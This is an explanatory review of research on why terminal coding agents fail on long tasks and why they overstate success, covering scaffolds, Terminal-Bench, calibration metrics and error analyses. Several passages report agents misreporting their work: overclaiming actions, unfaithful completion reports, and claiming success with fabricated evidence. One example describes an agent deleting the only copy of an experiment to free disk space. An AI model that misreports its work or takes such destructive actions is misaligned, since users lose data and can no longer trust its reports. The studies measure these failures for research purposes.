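# Why AI coding agents get stuck in the terminal and overstate their success

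## How terminal agents work and how their success and confidence are measured

A terminal agent is a language model that works on a task by typing commands into a text terminal, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are examples. People use them for jobs such as fixing a bug that spans several files, compiling an old program or analysing a folder of measurements, and one job can take hundreds of commands with nobody watching. The terminal suits language models because its input and output are text, and because a small set of commands can control almost anything on the machine.

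Many of these jobs are long-horizon tasks, meaning they take many steps and later steps can work only if earlier ones succeed. On these tasks, agents often lose track of the procedure or repeat commands that have already failed. They also often predict or report success that they have not achieved. Researchers have offered several explanations for each problem, and evaluating them requires some knowledge of how an agent runs and what each study counts as a failure, a mistake or a false claim.

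### The loop and the scaffold

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or harness), supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs its commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how this works in OpenAI's product. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and permissions, and the user's request. The model responds with either a request to use a tool (for instance, to run a command that lists the files in a folder) or a final message to the user. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes its final message.

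A step is one turn of this cycle and consists of some reasoning, one action and the action's output. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one task.

The model decides when the work is finished. In Bolin's example, it ends the loop and returns control to the user with a closing message that reads "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The actual result of the run is what the commands did to the files on the machine, but nothing in the basic loop compares the message with those files. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used an even simpler set-up for experiments with small open models. Each turn, the model writes a thought and a single shell command. It writes "submit" when it believes it has finished, which ends the run whether or not it is right.

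The scaffold also manages the model's memory. The prompt contains all the information the model has about the run so far, and it grows with every command. Each model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once. When a run gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Harbor's *Terminus-2*, the documentation of a scaffold common in research on terminal agents, describes one such procedure. Once fewer than 8,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) remain free, one model call summarises the history, a second uses only the summary to generate questions about anything important that seems to be missing, and a third answers those questions from the full history. The agent then continues with its instructions, the task, the summary and the answers. Late in a long run, an agent may therefore have only a condensed account of its own early commands.

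Scaffolds also differ in the tools they offer. Codex gives the model a shell tool, with a setting for how long a command may run, and a separate tool for updating a plan. Terminus, the predecessor of Terminus-2, has only one tool. According to Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025), this tool sends keystrokes to a live terminal session, so the model can open a text editor, scroll, or move through a menu with the arrow keys. Terminus never asks the user for help. Mammen and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, forbids interactive editors such as vi and nano.

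### What a Terminal-Bench task contains

Much of the evidence about terminal agents comes from Terminal-Bench, a public collection of tasks. It launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks in areas such as scientific workflows, network configuration and security holes. Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, the project's guide for contributors, specifies that each task has a written instruction, a Docker container, a human-written solution and tests. The instruction states what the agent must produce and names any file that the tests will look for. The agent works inside the container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The solution, usually a script of commands, shows that the task can be solved. Harbor, the software that now runs the benchmark, has an "Oracle" agent that runs this script as a check.

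According to the guide, the test file "validates the final state of the terminal". A run passes if that state satisfies the tests, and the quality of the agent's intermediate work doesn't affect the score. The harness copies the tests into the container after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot read them while it works. More recent versions of Terminal-Bench also move the agent's output files to a second container for grading, which prevents many ways of cheating.

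One of the original tasks concerns a Raman spectrum, a measurement of how a material scatters light. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a guide to the benchmark, reproduces the instruction, which gives the agent the output file of a measurement on graphene and asks it to fit two peaks, known as G and 2D, and write four numbers for each to results.json. The launch post describes how an agent running on Terminus failed this task. Physicists usually give Raman peaks in wavenumbers (inverse centimetres), but this file listed wavelengths in nanometres, and the agent looked for the peaks at their wavenumber positions. The fitting routine still returned numbers, but they were nonsense, such as negative amplitudes or enormous peak widths. The agent then announced a "sanity check" on the results and noticed nothing wrong.

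In the other failure from the launch post, Terminus with the model GPT-4.1 had to build a Linux kernel from source code. It installed nano, a text editor that takes over the screen and waits for keystrokes. It could not operate the editor properly and gave up instead of trying a different tool. Terminus could have written the text to a file with one command, and a prompt like the one Mammen and colleagues used would have ruled out nano. A failure that looks like the model's incompetence can therefore depend partly on the scaffold. Epoch AI similarly notes that each leaderboard score belongs to a pairing of model and agent software, because the software can change the result.

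Both failures are old, but they are still useful examples because they are small enough to understand in full. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that agents had struggled with small programs when the benchmark first appeared but "can now complete large-scale projects autonomously". The tasks have also grown. The original guide set a default time limit of three minutes, while version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allows eight hours.

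### Four kinds of measurement

**Outcome tests.** A Terminal-Bench score is an outcome test that records only whether each run passed or failed. This makes runs easy to score and the results fairly objective, provided the tests are sound, but it doesn't show where a failed run went wrong. A pass can also mislead. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. The agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the run still counted as solved.

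**Labels on each step.** To find where runs go wrong, people read the trajectories and mark the bad steps. Rahman and colleagues call a step an error when it meets three conditions: the agent commits to a thought or action that changes the state, rather than just reading a file; the choice is wrong on the evidence available at that point; and it takes the run off any path that could still solve the task. The agent may recover in a later step, so a run can contain an error and still pass. In the Raman run, the second condition depends on what the agent had already seen. If it had looked at the data and the numbers were plainly wavelengths, fitting at wavenumber positions was a mistake on the evidence it had.

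Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, went about it differently. They annotated 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs and recorded three moments in each. The decisive error is the step that, looking back over the whole trajectory, settled that the run would fail. Lock-in is the point after which they observed no correct recovery. They also noted when the first visible sign of trouble appeared, if it ever did. In their worked example the agent makes the decisive error at step 4, the run locks in at step 7, and a verification command exposes the problem at step 14. There were three steps in which the agent might have fixed things, then seven more in which the run was already lost and nothing showed it. (The order can vary. Sometimes the warning comes before lock-in and the agent still fails to recover.)

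These labels mark different things. Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake, judged by what the agent knew at the time. Zhao and colleagues use full hindsight to pick out the decisive error, which need not be the earliest in the run. Any figure for how early agents go wrong therefore depends on which error the annotators were looking for. Lock-in records that no recovery was observed, which does not show that recovery was impossible.

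Researchers usually check the reliability of such labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Rahman and colleagues report 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. Zhao and colleagues report between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the label, which is high for judgments of this sort. However, their annotators worked from a draft written by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and sharing a draft probably increased their agreement. They needed the draft because the full set of runs came to more than 63,000 steps. The work of labeling by hand also explains the interest in verifiers, which are separate models or programs that judge whether a step or a finished run is correct.

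The most direct way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask for a probability of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. Before the work starts, the estimating agent sees the task description and may read the code, but it may not run or change anything. During the work, it sees the trajectory so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it sees the finished patch (the proposed code change) already applied. A variant of this last condition tells the agent to look for bugs before it gives its estimate. On one task where the patch failed, the estimates were 72% before the work, 78% during it, 92% afterwards and 85% after looking for bugs.

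In these experiments, the estimate comes from a separate agent built on the same model as the agent that did the work. This second agent has read-only access to the code, so that it cannot see test results. The experiments therefore measure how well a model judges an agent like itself, which is close to self-knowledge but not the same. Confidence can also be measured without a stated number. Mammen and colleagues derive it from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words as it writes them, and from the model's internal activations.

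**Comparison of the final report with the trajectory.** The researcher checks what the agent told the user at the end against the record of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. A typical example is claiming to have read a file that the agent never opened. The definition does not depend on intent or on the quality of the work, so an agent that admits it read only half the files is not overclaiming, however poor the result.

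Smyth and colleagues tested this by asking agents to review collections of files. A program checks the commands and their output, and counts a file as touched if even one line unique to that file reached the agent. This is a generous standard, which makes a finding that an agent skipped a file harder to dispute. A language model then compares the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and sorts the incomplete reviews by whether the report admits the gap, doesn't mention it, or claims the review is complete.

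Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, study real conversations between developers and agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes. An agent that checks part of a feature and announces that all of it works may therefore be making an unfaithful claim, even if nothing in the trajectory flatly contradicts it. The absence of a test does not by itself make a claim unfaithful. This definition is broader than the one Smyth and colleagues use, so other things being equal, more reports will count as faulty under it, and the rates from the two studies should not be compared directly.

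### Calibration and discrimination

The common scores for elicited probabilities measure different properties. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, says 80% before each one, and solves three.

Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate. Here that is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

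Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and success rate across bins of predictions with similar confidence. Each bin is weighted by the number of predictions in it. All ten predictions here fall in one bin, so the ECE is also 0.50. With more bins, the two measures can differ. An agent that is too confident on some tasks and not confident enough on others may have an overconfidence near zero but a large ECE.

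The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Each of the three solved tasks contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the seven failures contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 4.60, which divided by ten tasks gives a Brier score of 0.46.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen solved task a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. With three successes and seven failures, the agent that says 80% every time ties on all 21 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

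If the agent instead says 30% every time, its overconfidence and ECE drop to zero, and its Brier score falls from 0.46 to 0.21. Its AUROC does not change, because all 21 pairs are still ties. The agent's confidence now matches its overall success rate but still doesn't show which tasks it solved. Conversely, an agent that says 90% on the three tasks it solves and 80% on the seven it fails is badly overconfident, yet it ranks every success above every failure.

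| What the agent says | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on every task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 30% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the solved tasks, 80% on the failed ones | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1 |

(The ECE in the last row treats 80% and 90% as separate bins.)

So calibration can improve with no gain in discrimination. When Kaddour and colleagues told a reviewer built on GPT-5.2-Codex to hunt for bugs, its ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30. But the instruction lowered its confidence almost equally on good patches (by 0.11) and bad ones (by 0.12), and its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. They got an ECE of 0.01 by leaving the prompt alone and applying Platt scaling, which passes the original confidence scores through a fitted curve. Because the curve rises, the scores stay in the same order, so the scaling cannot help anyone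 tell a good patch from a bad one.

Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a whole batch of work mostly needs calibration, because an accurate estimate that about 30% of the tasks will succeed is enough to decide. Someone with ten finished patches and time to review four needs discrimination, because ten identical estimates of 30% don't help them choose which four to review.

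### Why runs fail, and why agents say they succeeded

Outcome tests and step labels provide evidence about why runs fail. There are four competing explanations: small errors add up over long command sequences, agents build on assumptions they never check, planning errors and limited feedback prevent recovery, and the benchmarks and their software cause some of the failures. To study why agents say they succeeded, researchers ask them how likely they are to have succeeded and check their final reports. One explanation is that agents cannot tell their successes from their failures, and another is that they report more than their own records support.

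As Yang and colleagues point out, an agent can report an unfinished task accurately, and it can finish a task and describe the work wrongly. In the launch post's account, the nano run failed, with no claim of success. The Raman run failed because the agent fitted the peaks in the wrong units, which a better grasp of the data would have prevented. The "sanity check" raises the separate question of whether the agent described its work accurately. If it looked at the negative amplitudes and found them acceptable, it told the truth about checking but judged badly. If it never looked, its claim to have checked was false.

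## The view that small errors add up over long command sequences

The simplest explanation for failure on long tasks is that every command is another chance to make a mistake, so an agent may be very reliable at each command and still fail most long tasks. This explanation doesn't require a single conspicuous mistake like those in the Raman and nano runs.

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

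n = ln s / ln p

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 0.99⁴⁰ = 67% of 40-step tasks and half of tasks with ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69, steps. If it makes an error in only one of every thousand steps, it completes 96% of 40-step tasks and half of tasks with about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 40 steps | Success over 200 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
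| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.5% | almost 0 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 67% | 13% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 96% | 82% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 98% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Small gains in accuracy per step therefore let an agent complete much longer sequences. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that once p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can manage. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions, but it raises the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing without error from 69 to 138.

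The best large-scale support for this view comes from METR, a research organisation that compares AI agents' success on tasks with the time humans need for them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. If the rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and the task length an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks that the agent must all pass, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

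A good fit does not establish that mechanism, though. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes an alternative that fits about as well, in which a task's duration works like an opponent's rating in chess. This model treats longer tasks as harder opponents and doesn't assume a chain of subtasks.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Longer tasks usually require more planning and knowledge as well as more steps, so any of these could cause a drop in success. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes the need for planning and outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct total is 88 after "alarm" and 57 after "coach". The dictionary supplies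 all the knowledge and the sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

The answers were scored on task accuracy and turn accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Under the simple formula, task accuracy should decay while turn accuracy stays flat.

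The tests used seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. For the formula to give even odds at 15 steps, p would have to be about 95.5%, well below Qwen3-32B's first-turn accuracy. The models did worse than their early accuracy implied because their accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on.

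Models had near-perfect accuracy over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. When they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though the small models had all the knowledge the task required.

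### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Turn accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes, and in an ordinary run both happen together. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, choosing what share would be wrong, and then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors. The injected errors could not lower the score directly, because turn accuracy measures whether the model correctly updates the previous total, even if that total is wrong.

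Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. They suggest this happens because training teaches a language model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

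Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but scaling did not reduce self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped as more errors were injected into it.

Thinking before answering made the bigger difference. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason at length, held their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model focus on getting the task right rather than continuing the text. Another possible reason is that the experiment deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn more or less afresh, and its reasoning did not refer back to its old answers. Merely asking Gemma3 models to think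 step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

Thinking also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, even very large models managed no more than six. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the formula holds within a turn, these lengths correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% accuracy per step, so an increase of less than 0.2 percentage points is enough to go from 120 steps to more than 2,000.

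Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals used up the context window in one family and did almost nothing for the thinking models, which sometimes made new errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. But a terminal agent may need a file path from 80 commands ago. When a scaffold such as Terminus-2 summarises the history, it may leave out old mistakes or carry a mistaken belief forward in the summary.

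How far self-conditioning extends to real agent work is unclear. Sinha and colleagues used existing annotations of failed runs on three agent benchmarks to estimate how many resembled it, counting runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). However, an agent might repeat a mistake because its history misled it or because it never understood the problem, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging individual steps on these tasks is subjective.

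A later experiment shows another way an early error can last. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs, but the error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step after step 200. The task therefore had no single per-step probability p, because the model got worse at only some parts of a step as the run got longer.

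Serval then raised one counter value in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, the model returned to the right value within two steps. After the injected error, the model still added one correctly at each step, and those steps would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, so this is not quite self-conditioning. A single error can therefore make every later result wrong without making new errors more likely.

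Serval's experiment used a small model without thinking, and Sinha and colleagues ran their injection test on models from 2025, so the results do not show how strongly self-conditioning affects the thinking models behind terminal agents in late 2026. Those models also work in a different setting, since a scaffold like Codex keeps earlier commands and their output in the prompt. Longer sequences still reduce their accuracy on some tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one event must cause the next. At 13 stages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored roughly a fifth of what they had scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex, so part of the drop depended on the scaffold.

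### Making agent tasks longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened more realistic tasks in a controlled way. They define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. Buying headphones online might have an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if an inefficient agent takes 50 actions to do it. Failing agents often produce long runs, so counting an agent's steps would mix up the length of the task with the trouble the agent had.

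Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers web browsing, operating-system work in a shell, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms. For the shell and database tasks, they added steps that no agent could skip, such as extra permission checks. For the web and robot tasks, they joined several separate tasks into one. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and collected 3,132 trajectories, 1,137 of which succeeded.

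Success fell with length in every domain. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a gentle decline at first and then a sharp drop. If every step had the same chance p of succeeding, success would follow pⁿ and the largest losses would come at the beginning. Mixing easy and hard tasks would make the early fall even steeper. The later drop does not fit this pattern and suggests that the chance of error rises with length, or that the run hits some fixed limit. In one of their web examples, the agent wandered between pages until it reached the maximum of 60 steps.

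The robot results depart from the formula in another way. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks, then on 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, doubling the work would reduce 93% to about 86%, and reaching 41% would take about twelve times as much work. Combining the tasks evidently created new difficulties, as when the agent tried to pick up a second cube with a gripper that was still holding the first. The agent also had to write its whole plan in advance in this domain, so it couldn't notice and correct mistakes along the way.

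The drop on web and shell tasks may also be overstated. Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would inflate the starting success rate and therefore the first drop.

To find out why runs failed, they had a language model sort the failures into seven categories, after checking its labels against human ones on 40 trajectories (a kappa of 0.84). They state that planning errors and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. However, their published breakdowns divide the failures by domain and by model, not by length, so the claimed shift remains unproven. Planning errors made up 95% of failures with the robot arms, 79% with databases and 75% on the web. Shell work, the closest to what terminal agents do, was more varied: 37% planning errors, 26% misread instructions, 17% trouble with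 the environment and 15% memory limits. The two models also failed differently. Memory limits caused 18% of the GPT model's failures and 2% of Claude's. (The names of the models are not entirely certain, because a caption for these figures gives GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

One of the seven categories, "history error accumulation", nearly matches this view. It covers small early mistakes that persist and distort later work. The judge assigned it to 0.1% of shell failures and to none elsewhere. This is weaker evidence against the view than it appears, because the category overlaps heavily with the others. An early planning mistake that spoils the next 30 commands could reasonably go under planning. The paper's shell example of accumulation is also strange. The agent counts the word "error" in some log files, finds eight lines in its output instead of the expected seven, and then abruptly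 starts counting files in an unrelated directory.

### Without independent errors or perfect runs

The formula treats any error as fatal, but agents often notice a failed command and try something else. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error and 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none. Some errors therefore don't prevent an agent from completing the task, even when it doesn't recover from them.

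In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call pⁿ "only a baseline" and replace it with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. Without repairs, about 10% of runs have not irreversibly failed after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing the damage at each step, that share rises to about 60%.

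The simple formula also applies in this model, but with a different p. At any step, a contaminated run is five times as likely to be repaired as to fail, so only about one error in six becomes fatal. The rate of fatal errors is therefore roughly 0.5% per step instead of 3%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Success still falls with length, but the rate depends on unrepaired errors. Two agents that mistype equally often can differ greatly in how long a run they can complete if only one of them reads its error messages.

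Errors are not independent either. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found that one tool call outside the usual path to a solution raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call is also outside it, though an unusual call is not necessarily a wrong one. For a given average error rate, clustering increases the number of error-free runs. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong but the errors come in bursts of four. There are then a quarter as many bursts as errors, and about 90% of 40-step runs contain no errors, compared with 67% if errors are independent. The remaining runs, however, have several errors each and are probably harder to recover.

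In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. A more flexible curve fitted to the METR data showed that every model did better on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones, than a constant rate implies. One interpretation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

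But the same pattern can appear even if an agent's chance of failing at each step never falls during a task. If half of all tasks allow 99.9% accuracy per step and half allow only 97%, the average success rate is 63% at 40 steps. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the average at 80 steps would be 63% squared, or 39%. It is actually 51%, because most of the long tasks that agents complete are the easy kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that curves like METR's are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

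Ruiqi Zhao also tested an assumption behind most interpretations of such curves, that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the loss seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. So even if thinking before answering removes the effect of earlier mistakes, accuracy still depends on task length. A large project might similarly make even a terminal agent's first command harder to get right.

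The view that errors add up is correct in a weaker form. More steps mean more chances of a fatal error, and a small improvement per step can greatly extend what an agent completes. But no fixed per-step probability p, measured on short tasks, will predict success on long ones. The share of commands that go wrong is also a poor predictor, because an agent that reads the error message and fixes the problem loses only time. The errors that matter are those the agent fails to notice or cannot undo, and the formula does not explain why an agent would miss them.

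## The view that agents build on assumptions they never check

On this view, an agent may miss an error because it assumes something early in the run, such as which directory it is in or how an existing function behaves, and never checks it. Its later commands can all make sense given that assumption, so nothing looks wrong and the agent sees no reason to go back. If it is in the wrong directory, for example, it will fail even if it types every command correctly.

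The most detailed evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who marked the decisive error, lock-in and first visible sign of trouble in failed Terminal-Bench runs. They studied seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three scaffolds: OpenHands, Terminus 2 and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. About 71% of the runs came from an existing public collection, and the team produced the rest. To compare all 21 pairings of model and scaffold on the same tasks, they kept only the 89 tasks, out of 240, that every pairing had covered. (Terminal-Bench 2.0 also has 89 tasks, but this is a coincidence.) That left 1,794 runs, of which 610 passed and 1,184 failed.

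### Early errors and late signs

Half of the failed runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, and half had locked in by about step 12. Among runs that showed any outward sign of trouble, the first sign came at a median of about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

The median recovery window was only one step, although the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Suppose one run goes wrong at step 1 and locks in at step 12, a second goes wrong and locks in at step 7, and a third goes wrong at step 12 and locks in at step 13. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 11, 0 and 1 steps long, with a median of 1. The windows in the real runs also varied widely.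 In 39% of runs the decisive error left no step in which to recover, while 20% stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' statement that signs of trouble appear about ten steps after the decisive error. That figure is also the difference between two medians, and the median for signs of trouble excludes runs that never showed any.

### What sets off the decisive error

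Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them. They call an error epistemic if the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In a competence error, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. In an environment error, something outside the agent's control interfered.

| Group | Trigger | What happens | Share of failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
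| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | The agent acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | It ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | It misinterprets output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | It carries on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | It acts before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
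| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | It doesn't know the subject, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | It picks a reasonable strategy but can't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | An external obstacle stops the work | 8.8% |
| | Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

False premises are the largest single cause of failure. But only part of the epistemic group's 57.9% supports this view, because the group also includes agents that forgot a stated requirement, which is different from never testing an assumption. The two triggers that fit best, false premises and premature actions, account for 34% of failures. Adding the runs in which the agent misread output or ignored contrary evidence brings the total to 43%.

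### Two runs that started from a false belief

In one run, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history Git tracks. At step 2 it entered a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current directory. The command printed nothing, as a successful `cd` would, so the agent assumed it had worked, but it was still in /app, where it had started. By step 6 the run had locked in, and for the next 16 steps the agent wrote every page of the site in the wrong place without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to add the files to Git and got the error "not a git repository". Printing the current directory at step 3 would have revealed the mistake.

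The command probably failed silently because its search found no repository. In that case it is equivalent to `cd .`, which stays in the current directory and counts as a success. Puzzlingly, the published log shows no output from the two Git commands the agent ran at step 6, although Git normally prints an error outside a repository. If the log omits such an error, the agent had a warning 17 steps earlier than the annotation implies.

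In the other run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in mini-SWE-agent had to set up a shared folder at /srv/shared with rules about who could use it. It began with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This means only that the sudo program is missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. It tried another location and eventually built the folder in its home directory instead of at /srv/shared.

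The agent already had evidence against its belief. At step 2 it had run `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, which creates the folder and then, only if that works, tries to add a group of users. The only error was again "sudo: not found", so the first half must have worked and the folder existed. When the agent inspected its substitute folder at the end, the output listed root, the administrator account, as the owner, so the agent had held full rights all along.

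### What agents do after the error

Successful and failed runs differed in how the agent responded to errors, not in whether it made them. The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But before lock-in, agents reacted to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

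Part of that gap probably comes from the definition of lock-in. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to react. A failed run often locks in within a step or two of the decisive error, and a reaction after that point doesn't count. The failing agents may therefore have been more attentive than the two percentages suggest.

Agents rarely stopped once a run had locked in. Zhao and colleagues count the remaining steps as wasted, and they classified each failed run by what the agent mostly did in those steps.

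| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem wasted the most steps, as one would expect if the agent held a false belief. Such an agent notices that something is wrong but looks for the cause only among the things it already doubts. Repeating the same approach, which is what people usually mean by a stuck agent, was the main behaviour in only 15% of failed runs. A long recovery attempt was also a warning sign, since failed attempts took a median of 12 steps and successful ones took 5.

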